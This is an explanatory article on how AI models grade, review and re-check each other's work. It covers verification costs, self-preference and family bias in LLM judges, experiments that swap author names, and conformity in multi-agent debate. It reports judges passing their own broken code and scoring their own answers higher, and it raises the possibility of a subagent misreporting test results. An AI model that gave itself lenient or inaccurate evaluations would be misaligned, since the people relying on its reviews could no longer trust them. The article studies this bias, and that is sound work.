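# How AI models judge and re-check each other's work, and what the checking costs

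## What it means for one model to distrust another's work

AI models now check a good deal of what other AI models produce. They grade answers, review code and inspect the results of jobs they have delegated, often when the other model comes from a competing developer. The checking catches errors, but it takes time and money. Some users complain that certain models look down on work that isn't their own. "Distrust" here refers only to behaviour, such as giving low marks or repeating tests, and not to any feeling the model may have.

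Suppose a programmer is using Claude Fable 5.2 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug in a web service. The service caches results under the user's number alone, so user 7 at one customer company can receive data belonging to user 7 at another. Claude hands the fix to a cheaper OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Sol changes the cache key, adds a test, runs the whole test suite and returns a patch (the set of changed lines) with a note that all the tests pass. Claude then opens every file in the affected part of the program and reruns all the tests. They pass again, and Claude accepts the patch.

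The bug is a teaching example from *Models should verify each other*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, but the hand-over is a real product feature. OpenAI published a plugin for Claude Code in March 2026. *codex-plugin-cc* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how a user can delegate a problem to Codex to investigate and fix, or ask it for a review that leaves the code unchanged.

It's hard to tell from the outside whether Claude's second look was sensible, but its price is easy to estimate. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*), while Sol costs $2 and $10 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). As an invented example, suppose the fix takes 200,000 tokens of reading and 10,000 of writing. Sol would cost 50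 cents and Fable $2. If Sol does the fix and Fable then checks it by reading the same 200,000 tokens and writing 5,000, the check costs $1.80. The whole job then costs $2.30, more than if Fable had done the fix itself, though discounts for recently read text would lower the total. The $1.80 check is part of the verification overhead, the money, time and human attention spent on checking work rather than producing it.

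### Why people mix models

The most obvious reason to hand work from one model to another is price. In July 2026, Willison (2026) told Claude Code to pick a suitable lower-power model for each coding task and run it as a helper, to save the expensive model's tokens. Models also suit different kinds of work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. Both belong to the same model family, meaning one developer's line of models, such as Claude or GPT.

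Getting a second opinion is one reason to have a model from another family review a model's work. Copilot, the coding assistant of the software-hosting company GitHub, includes a built-in critic called the rubber duck agent, named after programmers' habit of explaining their code to a rubber duck. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the critic deliberately runs on a different model from the one doing the work, so a Claude session may get a GPT critic. GitHub argues that a model reviewing its own output brings the same training data and blind spots to the review. This complicates complaints that models scrutinize other families' work too much, because the customer may have paid for that scrutiny.

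Constellation Research's *LLMs jockey for higher position as graders, reviewers, orchestrators* argues that model makers want their models to be graders because a grader ranks above the model it grades. It points to Microsoft, whose Researcher agent has an Anthropic model grade OpenAI's output.

### Who does what

A judge is a model that scores or compares outputs without changing them. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a typical judge. In a single call, the model receives a list of criteria, such as factual accuracy and completeness, and returns a score from 0.0 to 1.0 and a pass or fail grade.

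A writer produces the work, and a reviewer then checks or revises it. Setups differ on whether the reviewer may edit the work. GitHub's critic can read the code but can't edit it. The reviewer in the UT Austin slides can't edit either. It returns numbered findings, and the writer must answer each one by changing the code, objecting with evidence, investigating, or acknowledging the finding if it is minor. A reviewer with write access can fix whatever it flags without telling anyone, and then no one can object if the fix is wrong. A regression is a correct result that becomes wrong because a reviewer changed it.

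A lead agent splits a job into parts and delegates each part to a subagent. Each subagent has its own context window, the text a model can take in at once, so the lead usually sees what the subagent returns but little of how the subagent produced it.

One model can hold several of these roles in a single job. In the cache example, Fable is the lead agent and becomes the reviewer when the patch arrives. Sol is both the subagent and the writer. The example has no judge because nobody asked for a mark.

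### Score, tone, checking and redoing

People who say that one model distrusts another's work may have any of four observations in mind:

- a lower score, where a judge gives the work a worse mark or prefers something else to it
- a disparaging tone, where the model's remarks about the work are curt, dismissive or condescending
- more checking, where the model opens more files, runs more tests or asks for more evidence before it accepts the work
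- redoing, where the model throws the work away, or rewrites it so heavily that little of it remains

They would often go together in a person, but in a model each can easily occur without the others, partly because the model's instructions and the software around it shape each one separately.

A judge can give a patch a low score, such as 0.4 out of 1.0, in a single call without opening a file. Heavy checking can also end in full marks, as when a lead agent told to verify every change to a payment system re-tests excellent work. And sometimes heavy reading has nothing to do with doubt. *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's site, describes a lead agent that suggested checking on its running helpers. The essay attributes the high token use that followed to the status tool, which pulled a helper's full raw transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, into the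 main thread when a short summary would have been enough. A lead may also reread files because it needs them for the next step, and a token count can't distinguish either case from distrust.

Tone is an even weaker sign of distrust. The review format in the UT Austin slides includes findings but no praise, so a reviewer that follows it will sound cold about everyone's code. A courteous model can thank a subagent warmly and then rewrite the whole patch. Studying tone requires measuring it directly, and *Opus 5.5 is the most condescending model* (micjm, 2026) offers a usable method. micjm took the closing messages from about 3,000 head-to-head contests between AI agents, removed the agents' identities and had a rater pick the more condescending side of each pair. A second round compared confidence, because a rater might confuse the two. The ranking concerns how models come across to their users,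 so it has no bearing on how they treat each other.

A model can also redo work without checking it. A lead that discards a patch unread and writes its own has done no checking, yet it has rejected the work more completely than a lead that spends an hour testing the patch and then accepts it. Comment counts are easy to collect from public code, but they are also a weak measure of distrust. GitHub configures its critic not to comment on style or naming. A reviewer without that setting would leave more comments on the same code, but might not rate it any lower.

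### When distrust is justified

If another model's work contains more errors, marking it lower and checking it more is accurate. Bias is the part of the distrust that the error rate doesn't justify. Suppose Sol's patches for bugs of this kind fail 12% of the time and a Claude subagent's fail 6% of the time. A lead then has good reason to check Sol's patches more closely. If both fail 6% of the time and the lead still checks Sol's twice as often, the extra checking is bias. It is harder to judge a case where Sol fails twice as often but gets ten times the scrutiny. Separating the justified part from the biased part requires knowing how much checking each failure rate deserves. Roughly, a check is worth doing when the harm it is expected to prevent outweighs the effort it takes. Checking beyond that point is over-review, which even an impartial model can do.

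Researchers have focused most on the opposite problem, self-preference, which is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from elsewhere. Family bias is the same tendency toward output from other models in its family. For example, a Fable lead shows family bias if it judges a smaller Claude's patches more leniently than equally good patches from Sol.

The difficulty is telling whether answers are "of equal quality." *Play Favorites* (2025) points out that a judge that gives itself the highest marks may simply have written the best answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes taking the score a judge gives its own answer, subtracting an outside "gold" judgment that stands in for the answer's real quality, and counting only the difference as bias.

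Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, show why even a perfect answer key isn't enough. Their starting point is a judge that compares its own answer with a rival's, many times over. Bias, on the simple definition, is the average probability that the judge votes for itself minus the share of cases in which its answer really was better. Write Acc for that share, ILSP (illegitimate self-preference) for the probability that the judge votes for itself when its answer was worse, and LSP (legitimate self-preference) for the probability that it does so when its answer was better. Then

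bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

The first term is the share of all comparisons in which the judge votes for its own answer when it is worse, and the second is the share in which it votes against its own answer when it is better. As an invented example, the judge's answer is better in 70% of comparisons and worse in the other 30%. It votes for its own answer in 90% of the cases where that answer is better and 50% of the cases where it is worse. The first term is then 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, the second is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and the bias is 0.15 − 0.07 = 0.08.

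But the 50% comes from questions the judge got wrong, which are disproportionately questions it can't do. A judge that can't tell which answer is right will vote more or less at random, so about half its votes will go to its own wrong answer even if it doesn't favour itself. To control for this, Roytburg and colleagues keep the question and the rival's answer but replace the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from a third model. If the judge now votes for the third model's answer 45% of the time, only the remaining 5 percentage points count as preference for itself.

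The same reasoning applies to code. A lead agent may re-test a patch three times because it can't follow the code. It would be useful to know whether the agent does the same with an equally confusing patch from a model in its own family.

When the lead knows who wrote the work, the name can be evidence. If Sol has the worse record on this kind of bug, and the patch is too long to verify by eye, it may be quite reasonable to treat two identical patches differently because one carries Sol's name. An experiment in which a name shifts the marks therefore shows that the name matters, but whether the shift is too large depends on the models' actual records.

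### Accepting work too readily

Models can also check too little, accepting another model's work because it looks finished. This may do more harm than checking too much, because nobody notices it at the time. Pandey's *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard* describes how it happens. An agent misreads an ambiguous requirement near the start. Everything it builds afterwards, including the tests, is consistent with the misreading, so the build and tests pass, the reviewer finds nothing wrong, and the change is merged.

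UT Austin lists some of the ways a model's review can go wrong. A reviewer that has seen the writer's diagnosis tends to anchor on it. A reviewer from the same model family has the same blind spot as the writer. A model also drifts toward approval when it adopts a helpful tone.

The cache bug also shows that the amount of checking is a poor guide to its value, because a lead agent can run redundant checks on a patch and still skip an informative one. Claude reran the tests that Sol had already run, which was bound to give the same result unless Sol had misreported it. Sol wrote the new test itself, and if that test happens to use two customers with different user numbers, it passes with the bug still in place. The informative check is to run the new test against the old code and confirm that it fails, which takes less work than rereading every file.

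### What a clean test needs

To find bias in any of the four behaviours, an experimenter needs work of known quality and must vary only the author or only the author's name. Blinding means hiding from a judge or reviewer which model produced the work, so that only the real author varies. It shows whether the judge responds to something in the work itself, such as a familiar style. To measure the effect of the name, the experimenter keeps the work the same and changes the name on it.

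*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling a model who made a selection changes how it judges that selection. Ten models each picked 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences, so no model's prose style could give it away. The same ten models then judged the selections, first blind and then with a label that read either "your own selection" or "another language model". The label was true half the time. It named no model, so no particular company's reputation could affect the result, though a strong model might still reasonably expect the average other model to do worse than itself. For the labelled round, the researchers paired selections whose overall blind scores from that judge were within a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. This matches quality only as that judge sees it, which is a weaker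 control than an independent measure, but story ingredients have no answer key.

The analysis of the blind round also distinguishes harsh judges from biased ones. A model that gives low scores to all work, including its own, is not biased against other models in particular, and the only way to tell is to have it score its own work and that of several other models.

For the cache job, a clean test might give the same lead agent 100 patches, half correct and half with a planted error. The lead would receive each patch several times, attributed to a Claude model, to Sol or to no one, with the same tools and instructions each time. The experimenter would separately log the files opened, the tests run, the lines rewritten and the final verdict. The test needs the broken patches because without them a lead that accepts everything would look ideal. No published experiment appears to have done this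 for re-testing. Scores are much easier to collect, and they make up most of the controlled evidence.

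## Do AI judges favour their own family? The scoring experiments

Most of the AI judges researchers have tested score their own answers higher than outside judges do. Many also score other models in their family generously. There are enough exceptions that it isn't safe to assume any particular judge is biased. How much of the generosity is bias is also disputed, since a strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are good, and a confused model may do so by accident.

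None of these experiments measures tone or repeated checking.

### Separating bias from quality

For *Play Favorites*, a team at Amazon Web Services gave 596 prompts to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B, and collected 5,364 answers. All nine models are long out of date, so the results are history, but the method is still useful. Three trained people rated every answer on six qualities, such as completeness and helpfulness, and the average of their ratings stood for the answer's real quality. The nine models then rated the same answers, including their own. The team fitted this equation to the ratings:

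judge's score = α + δ + β × (human score) + γ × (own) + λ × (sibling) + η + error

"Own" equals 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. "Sibling" equals 1 if another model in the judge's family wrote it. The term α is a common starting level, δ is the judge's general leniency or harshness, β is how closely its marks follow the human ones, and η allows for differences between the six qualities. The self-bias, γ, is how much higher the judge scores its own answers after the equation accounts for these terms. The family bias, λ, is the same measure for siblings' answers.

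The paper illustrates this with a judge whose β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, leaving out the other terms. People rate the judge's own answer and another model's answer at 0.5 each. The judge gives the other model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and its own 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65. If people had rated the judge's own answer at only 0.2, the judge would have given it 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.41, almost the same as the other model's 0.4. Anyone comparing those two scores without the human ratings would think the judge was fair.

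The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mainly for being unfaithful to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02, but most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, so a difference of that size can decide which model ranks higher.

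These results held up when the team controlled for answer length, dropped the weakest models, or replaced the human ratings with ratings from other models. The human ratings are still a weak point. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but mostly because nearly everything got a high mark. On a measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, they averaged only 0.28. If GPT-4o's answers were better in a way that raised GPT-4o's scores but not the human ratings, the equation would count the difference as self-bias.

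### Favouring siblings

Family bias matters more than self-preference for a lead agent that chooses between a subagent from its own family and one from a competitor. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured family bias separately from self-preference by never having a judge score its own text. The study used four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total.

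The Yi and Qwen judges each favoured their own family's answers by 7.6 percentage points, compared with how often those answers won when the other three families judged. Counting ties as half a win, Yi answers won 49.7% of comparisons with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the others. Qwen answers won 62.0% with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with the others. Yi's answers were the weakest of the four families' and Qwen's the strongest, so looking only at how often each judge preferred its own family would have made the Qwen judge seem heavily biased and the Yi judge seem fair.

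Judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers, by between 3.4 points (Llama) and 8.4 points (Gemma). Adding blind human verdicts on a subset of the pairs did not shrink the effect. Answer order was a bigger problem, as the judges changed their pick in 55.4% of cases when the same two answers were swapped.

What makes two models "family" is less clear. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and then score each other's captions. After adjusting for how generous each judge was and how well each model's captions did overall, they found that all 12 favoured their own captions. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured two successors that had inherited some of its components or training data. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, strongly favoured each other too. Shared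 training data might explain this, though the companies don't disclose enough to check. If it does, the developer's name is an imperfect guide to which models a judge will favour.

### When a computer can check the marks

Human ratings are unnecessary if the judge's task has a definite answer. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied judges that work through a rubric, a list of criteria that each get a yes or a no. In one experiment, they took 177 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and turned each hidden test into a criterion. The judge had to say whether a piece of code would pass the test, and running the code gave the true answer. Twelve models wrote code, and the same twelve judged all of it.

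Their measure looks only at tests that the code really failed. It takes the share of these that the judge wrongly marked as passed when the code was its own, and divides it by the average share for models outside its family:

self-preference ratio = (own failures marked as passed) ÷ (unrelated models' failures marked as passed)

GPT-5's own code failed 337 tests, and GPT-5 marked 128 of those (38.0%) as passed. It made the same mistake on only 1.88% of the tests that unrelated models' code failed. The ratio of the two rates, which would be 1 if there were no self-preference, is about 20, the highest of the twelve judges.

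| Judge | Own failures marked as passed | Unrelated models' failures marked as passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

The ratio alone can mislead. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 let through the same share of their own failures, but GPT-5's ratio is more than ten times higher, mostly because it hardly ever missed a failure in other models' code. Llama 4 Maverick has a lower ratio than either Claude model but a wider gap between the two columns, about 20 percentage points compared with 13 for Sonnet and 16 for Haiku.

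Judges were also lenient towards other models in their own family. The same calculation gave ratios of 11.91 for GPT-5, 1.70 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

This is a different fault from the one users complain about. The ratio ignores code that works, so it can't show whether a judge marks down good work by other models. GPT-5 correctly failed another model's broken code 98% of the time, but it didn't apply the same standard to its own code. A lead agent with this bias would check a competitor's patches with about the right amount of care and its own family's with too little.

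The bias also depends on the task. When the criteria were simple instructions such as "no commas", nearly all the ratios were slightly above 1, but few were clearly distinguishable from 1. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, the reference was a majority vote of five models. GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of about 4 points out of 100 relative to how it scored the others. The two Claude models had ratios of 0.90 and 0.93, which suggests they were, if anything, slightly strict with themselves. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) used questions from several fields and found self-preference in five of six judges. The sixth, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a bias close to zero, possibly because leniency in some fields cancelled strictness in others.

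### Length, familiarity and self-recognition

Most of these experiments hid the models' names, so something in the work itself must have caused the leniency. Pombal and colleagues checked three possible causes.

One factor is length. When each judge's own outputs were sorted into quarters by length, the combined ratio on the programming problems was 0.90 for the shortest quarter and 5.32 for the longest. Long programs are harder to check, which may make a judge more likely to treat its own code as correct. Length made only a small difference on the medical conversations and no consistent difference on simple instructions.

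Another possible explanation is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts a text. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model. If judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, they will favour their own writing even without recognising it, and probably writing by other models in their family too.

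The evidence is mixed on how much of the family effect familiarity explains. Pombal and colleagues compared outputs with similar perplexity, using the nine judges whose weights are public. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs, the ratio on programming problems was still 1.48, so familiarity did not explain the whole effect. But the judges' own outputs rarely fell into the other three quarters, which left little to compare there. Awuni and colleagues found a larger role for familiarity. On average, judges gave each token of a same-family answer about twice the probability they gave a token from another family's answer. Accounting for this shrank the family effect by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity caused that 61%, because models in the same family have a lot else in common.

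Rewriting the text comes closer to a causal test. In *Beyond the Surface*, a third model rewrote both competitors' answers in the same "attractive" style while keeping the content. Before the rewrite, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own answers 18.7 percentage points more often than the outside "gold" judges did. Afterwards, the gap was 7.2 points. Style seems to account for much of the bias, at least in that older model.

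The last candidate is self-recognition. Pombal and colleagues asked each of the nine judges whether it had written each output, then grouped the outputs it had actually written by whether it said yes or no. On programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs the judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. The gap was smaller for medical conversations, at 1.01 against 0.78, and there was hardly any gap for simple instructions.

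When a program seems convincing, a judge may be more likely both to pass it and to claim it as its own work. Because both replies come from the same model, they could be linked in this way even if recognising its own work doesn't make the judge more lenient. Telling these explanations apart takes an experiment that changes what the judge is told about who wrote the program, as Chae and colleagues did with their labels.

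### Preference or confusion?

A judge may also pass its own broken code because it misinterprets the programming problem in the same way it did when it wrote the code.

Some of Pombal and colleagues' results point this way. Mistakes by stronger models were harder for the whole panel to spot. GPT-oss-120B was even more lenient with GPT-5's failures (a ratio of 8.95) than with its own (5.97). This could be family bias, but it could also be because GPT-5's bugs are unusually subtle. The team therefore compared GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, on 209 tests that both models' code had failed. GPT-5's ratio was 5.45, well below 20 but far above 1. The match is still imperfect, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, and one bug may be much easier to spot than the other.

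The substitution control that Roytburg and colleagues built around this problem has four steps:

1. Pick the questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a rival's. An answer key decides this where there is one, and uninvolved models decide it for open-ended tasks.
2. Show the judge its own answer and the rival's, and record the probability that it votes for its own. Do this in both orders and take the average, because many judges favour a position.
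3. Find other models whose answers to the same question also lost to that rival. Put each one in place of the judge's answer and record the probability again.
4. Subtract the average for the substitutes from the judge's figure, question by question, and test whether the average difference is above zero.

They used this to rerun four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, 23.3 percentage points more often than for the substitutes. Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong programs 29.6% of the time, only 1 point more often than for other models' wrong programs. On news summaries, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summary 49.2% of the time, but chose the substitutes more often.

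On average across all the tests, the substitutes accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the tests still showed a statistically significant preference for the judge's own answers.

The 10.4% doesn't prove that self-preference is negligible. The starting figure counts every vote a judge gave to its own wrong answer, including the votes that guessing alone would produce. Most of the judges were also small or old, and the small ones guessed a lot. Among the larger models, the remaining preference was often 10 to 20 percentage points, enough to change the result of a close comparison.

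The control can reverse which models look biased. *Beyond the Surface* reported that larger judges were fairer, with its bias score for Qwen 2.5 falling from 41.7 points in the 0.5B version (half a billion parameters) to 2.1 in the 14B version. Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the released data and found an excess of −0.2 points for the 0.5B model, 9.2 for the 14B and 11.9 for the 32B. The 0.5B model chose almost at random, which looks like strong favouritism when the rival's answer is usually better. The larger models were better judges, but more of their bias was real.

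A substitute's error can still be more obvious than the one in the judge's own answer. To control for this, the team kept only the substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar, though noisier. This is reassuring, because a judge that makes the same mistake as another model should rate both models' versions of it equally well.

Asking the judge to reason before voting didn't reliably help, and it often increased self-preference in Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues saw something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5 on simple instructions. With more reasoning, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6.

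### Newer judges

The most recent large test used models much closer to today's. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, took 620 questions that practising US doctors had asked a medical search service. Eight models answered them, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which.

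For each answer, the team compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Since every judge assigns the ranks 1 to 8, an answer's average rank was about 3.4 from its own model and about 4.7 from the others. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. Showing the names reduced the bias slightly.

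Random ranking can't easily explain this result. A judge that ranked at random would put its own answer around the middle on average, which would overrate weak answers and underrate strong ones, but here the strong models favoured themselves too. Taste could still explain it. A model trained to value thorough, cautious answers will tend to write them and to rank them first, whoever wrote them. Ansari and colleagues compare each judge with other models rather than with doctors, so their main measure can't show whose taste is better.

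Whether the cause is taste or self-recognition may not matter much to someone choosing a judge, since either one skews the ranking. The cause matters more for the claim that models mark work down because it isn't their own, since a judge with a strong taste for one style would score a competitor's answer just as highly if it were written in that style.

Not every recent test finds the bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark for risks to children, uses three frontier models as judges and also grades those models' own responses. It checked whether any judge reported fewer failures for its own family and found no strong pattern. The check was for a bias large enough to change the benchmark's conclusions, so it could have missed a small one. Taste may also matter less when deciding whether a response is acceptable than when ranking eight good answers. Anthropic has its own self-preference test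 for Claude.

### Correcting a judge from the inside

The usual remedy is a panel of judges from different families. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges on the programming problems, the ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's code and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Some bias remained, partly because judges from different families often miss the same failures. A panel of five also costs several times as much as one judge.

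Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried to remove the bias from a single judge by changing its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared its own one-sentence news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three models from other families served as gold judges. If Llama chose its own summary and the gold judges chose GPT-3.5's, the vote counted as biased.

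The team recorded Llama's activations during biased votes and during fair ones, averaged each set, and subtracted the biased average from the fair one. The result is a steering vector, a list of numbers that points from biased voting towards fair voting. They added a small multiple of it to the activations in one of Llama's middle layers while it was judging. They also tried a second method, which adjusts the vector step by step until the model switches to the answer the gold judges preferred. They built each kind of vector twice, once with the summaries labelled by author and once without.

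Three of the four vectors flipped 97% of the biased votes. Adding a warning about self-preference to Llama's instructions flipped none of them, and fine-tuning Llama on the gold judges' choices flipped 49%.

Steering had severe side effects. Depending on the vector, it also reversed between 47% and 93% of the votes in which Llama had rightly preferred its own summary, and between 20% and 83% of those in which it had rightly preferred GPT-3.5's. When the summaries were labelled with their authors, the subtraction method flipped 97% of the biased votes, 93% of the justified votes for itself and 20% of the correct votes for GPT-3.5. Always voting for the rival would have produced flip rates of 100%, 100% and 0%, so that vector seems mainly to have made Llama vote against itself, whichever summary was better. Fine-tuning corrected only half as many biased votes, but it is arguably the better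 fix because it flipped just 11% of the justified self-votes and 8% of the correct votes for GPT-3.5.

Even the 97% may overstate the benefit, because many of the votes that steering "corrected" may have been right in the first place. When Barzdukas and colleagues had people check the gold judges' decisions, the people agreed with the judges 80.2% of the time overall, but only 43.8% of the time on the votes that counted as biased.

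## What changes when the author's name is shown, hidden or swapped

Most of the scoring experiments hid the authors' names, so they can't show whether a judge reacts to who wrote a text. Other researchers have kept the text the same and changed only the name on it, which is the closest anyone has come to a clean test of prejudice against another model. The name affects the score, but not reliably in favour of the judge's own model family. When models can read each other's answers and revise their own, they defer to the other model more often than they stick to their first answer.

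### Real names on the same text

The best-known name-swap experiment is in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025). ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a short blog post for each of the same ten titles. Each model then judged all 30 posts with no author named, with the right names and with two sets of wrong names. It picked the best post for each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

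This is how often each judge picked its own post as the best of the three:

| Judge | No name | Its own name | A false name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 44.7% | 25.8% (as Gemini) |
| Gemini | 45.3% | 11.3% | 51.4% (as Claude) |
| Claude | 46.7% | 60.0% | 18.5% (as Gemini), 54.2% (as ChatGPT) |

Claude's name raised scores and Gemini's lowered them, whichever model was judging. Gemini almost stopped voting for its own posts when they carried its own name, and voted for them most often when they carried Claude's. Gemini's posts won 7% to 12% of ChatGPT's and Claude's votes when names were hidden, but 1.3% of ChatGPT's and none of Claude's when the right names were shown. This looks more like a shared view of Gemini's reputation than rivalry, since Gemini was just as hard on its own posts.

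In Saraf and colleagues' figures for the first set of false names, Gemini voted mostly for posts labelled Claude, and Claude mostly for posts labelled ChatGPT. This doesn't fit their statement that the judges favoured work labelled as their own in that round.

The votes also exaggerate the effect, because a slight preference can decide a whole vote. The ratings never changed by more than 12 points out of 100. The smaller differences may be noise, since there were only ten titles and no significance tests.

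In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) ran a much larger test on recent models. Popov wrote the four texts, including a piece on junior chess in Wales and a sample exam answer, so no judge could favour its own style. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon marked each text from 0 to 10. Only the filename changed, and it named an AI model, a person or nobody. Each judge marked every combination of text and filename 152 times, for a total of 10,944 marks.

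The average shifts were small. Compared with a file that named nobody, Sonnet added more points for a rival's name (0.28) than for its own, Claude (0.18). Argon took off 0.18 for a rival's name and almost as much, 0.13, for its own, Gemini. Sol took off 0.02 for a rival's name and 0.06 for its own.

The author's name affected scores on individual texts much more than the averages suggest. Sonnet scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher under Claude's name than under its rivals' names, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower. The effect also depended on how the text reached Sonnet. Claude's name added about 0.7 points to the exam answer when Popov sent it through OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to models. The name made no difference when a Claude Opus agent passed the text on to Sonnet, and it lowered the score by nearly 0.3 points when Sonnet opened the text as a file. Testing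 a judge on a single document could easily give the wrong direction for its bias.

In a second study, Popov had models from the three families write 90 texts, which made it possible to compare the effects of the name and the writing. With no name shown, Argon scored its own family's texts 0.55 points higher than its general leniency and the writer's overall standard would predict. Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than predicted, and Sonnet scored its own 0.28 points lower. Replacing a rival's name on those texts with the judge's own added only 0.16 points for Argon and 0.02 for the other two, so something in the writing mattered far more than the name. All three judges did score texts about 0.1 points lower under AI names than under human names.

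### "Your own" and "another language model"

To keep models' reputations from affecting the scores, Chae and colleagues labelled the story ingredients only as "your own selection" or "another language model". In the blind round, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. This preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the harshness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

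With labels, it came back. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale when the label called it the judge's own, regardless of who had really made it. Comparing the labelled scores with the blind ones shows whether a judge marked itself up or marked others down:

| Judge | Change under "your own" | Change under "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
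| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Six of the ten judges marked their own work up and other models' work down, as Gemini and Kimi did. GPT-5.5 only marked others down, while Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek only marked themselves up (DeepSeek's +0.10 is within the noise). Both biases have much the same effect on a ranking, since either one favours the judge's own work. The difference matters more when a lead agent decides whether to accept a subagent's work. A judge like GPT-5.5 would reject some work from other models that it would have accepted unlabelled, while a judge like Opus 4.7 would not.

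"Another language model" could be a sibling of the judge, so this experiment measures self-preference and its reverse, with no information about family bias.

Chae and colleagues repeated the test with 90 research proposals, after Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten them all in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points out of ten and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. The shift was smaller than for the story ingredients.

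Merely telling a model that an AI wrote something seems to have little effect on how the model judges it. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how far models agreed with statements attributed to an AI, to "a person" or to nobody. Attributing a statement to an AI lowered agreement by less than 1% in Mistral, DeepSeek and Grok models, and attributing it to "a person" also lowered their agreement slightly. OpenAI's o3-mini agreed slightly more with either attribution than with none.

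### Clinging to an answer or giving in

In all of these tests, the judge marks somebody's work and does not return to it. In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. A biased model can err by keeping its own first answer too readily or by adopting a peer's too readily.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, separate the two. They look only at cases where an agent and its peer disagreed. Conformity is how often the agent switches to the peer's answer, and obstinacy is how often it repeats its own. A gap between them isn't necessarily bias, because the agent may have had good reason to find one answer more plausible. In their mathematical model, an agent holds a certain amount of belief in each possible answer. Reading an answer adds some weight to it, and the weight can depend on whose answer it was:

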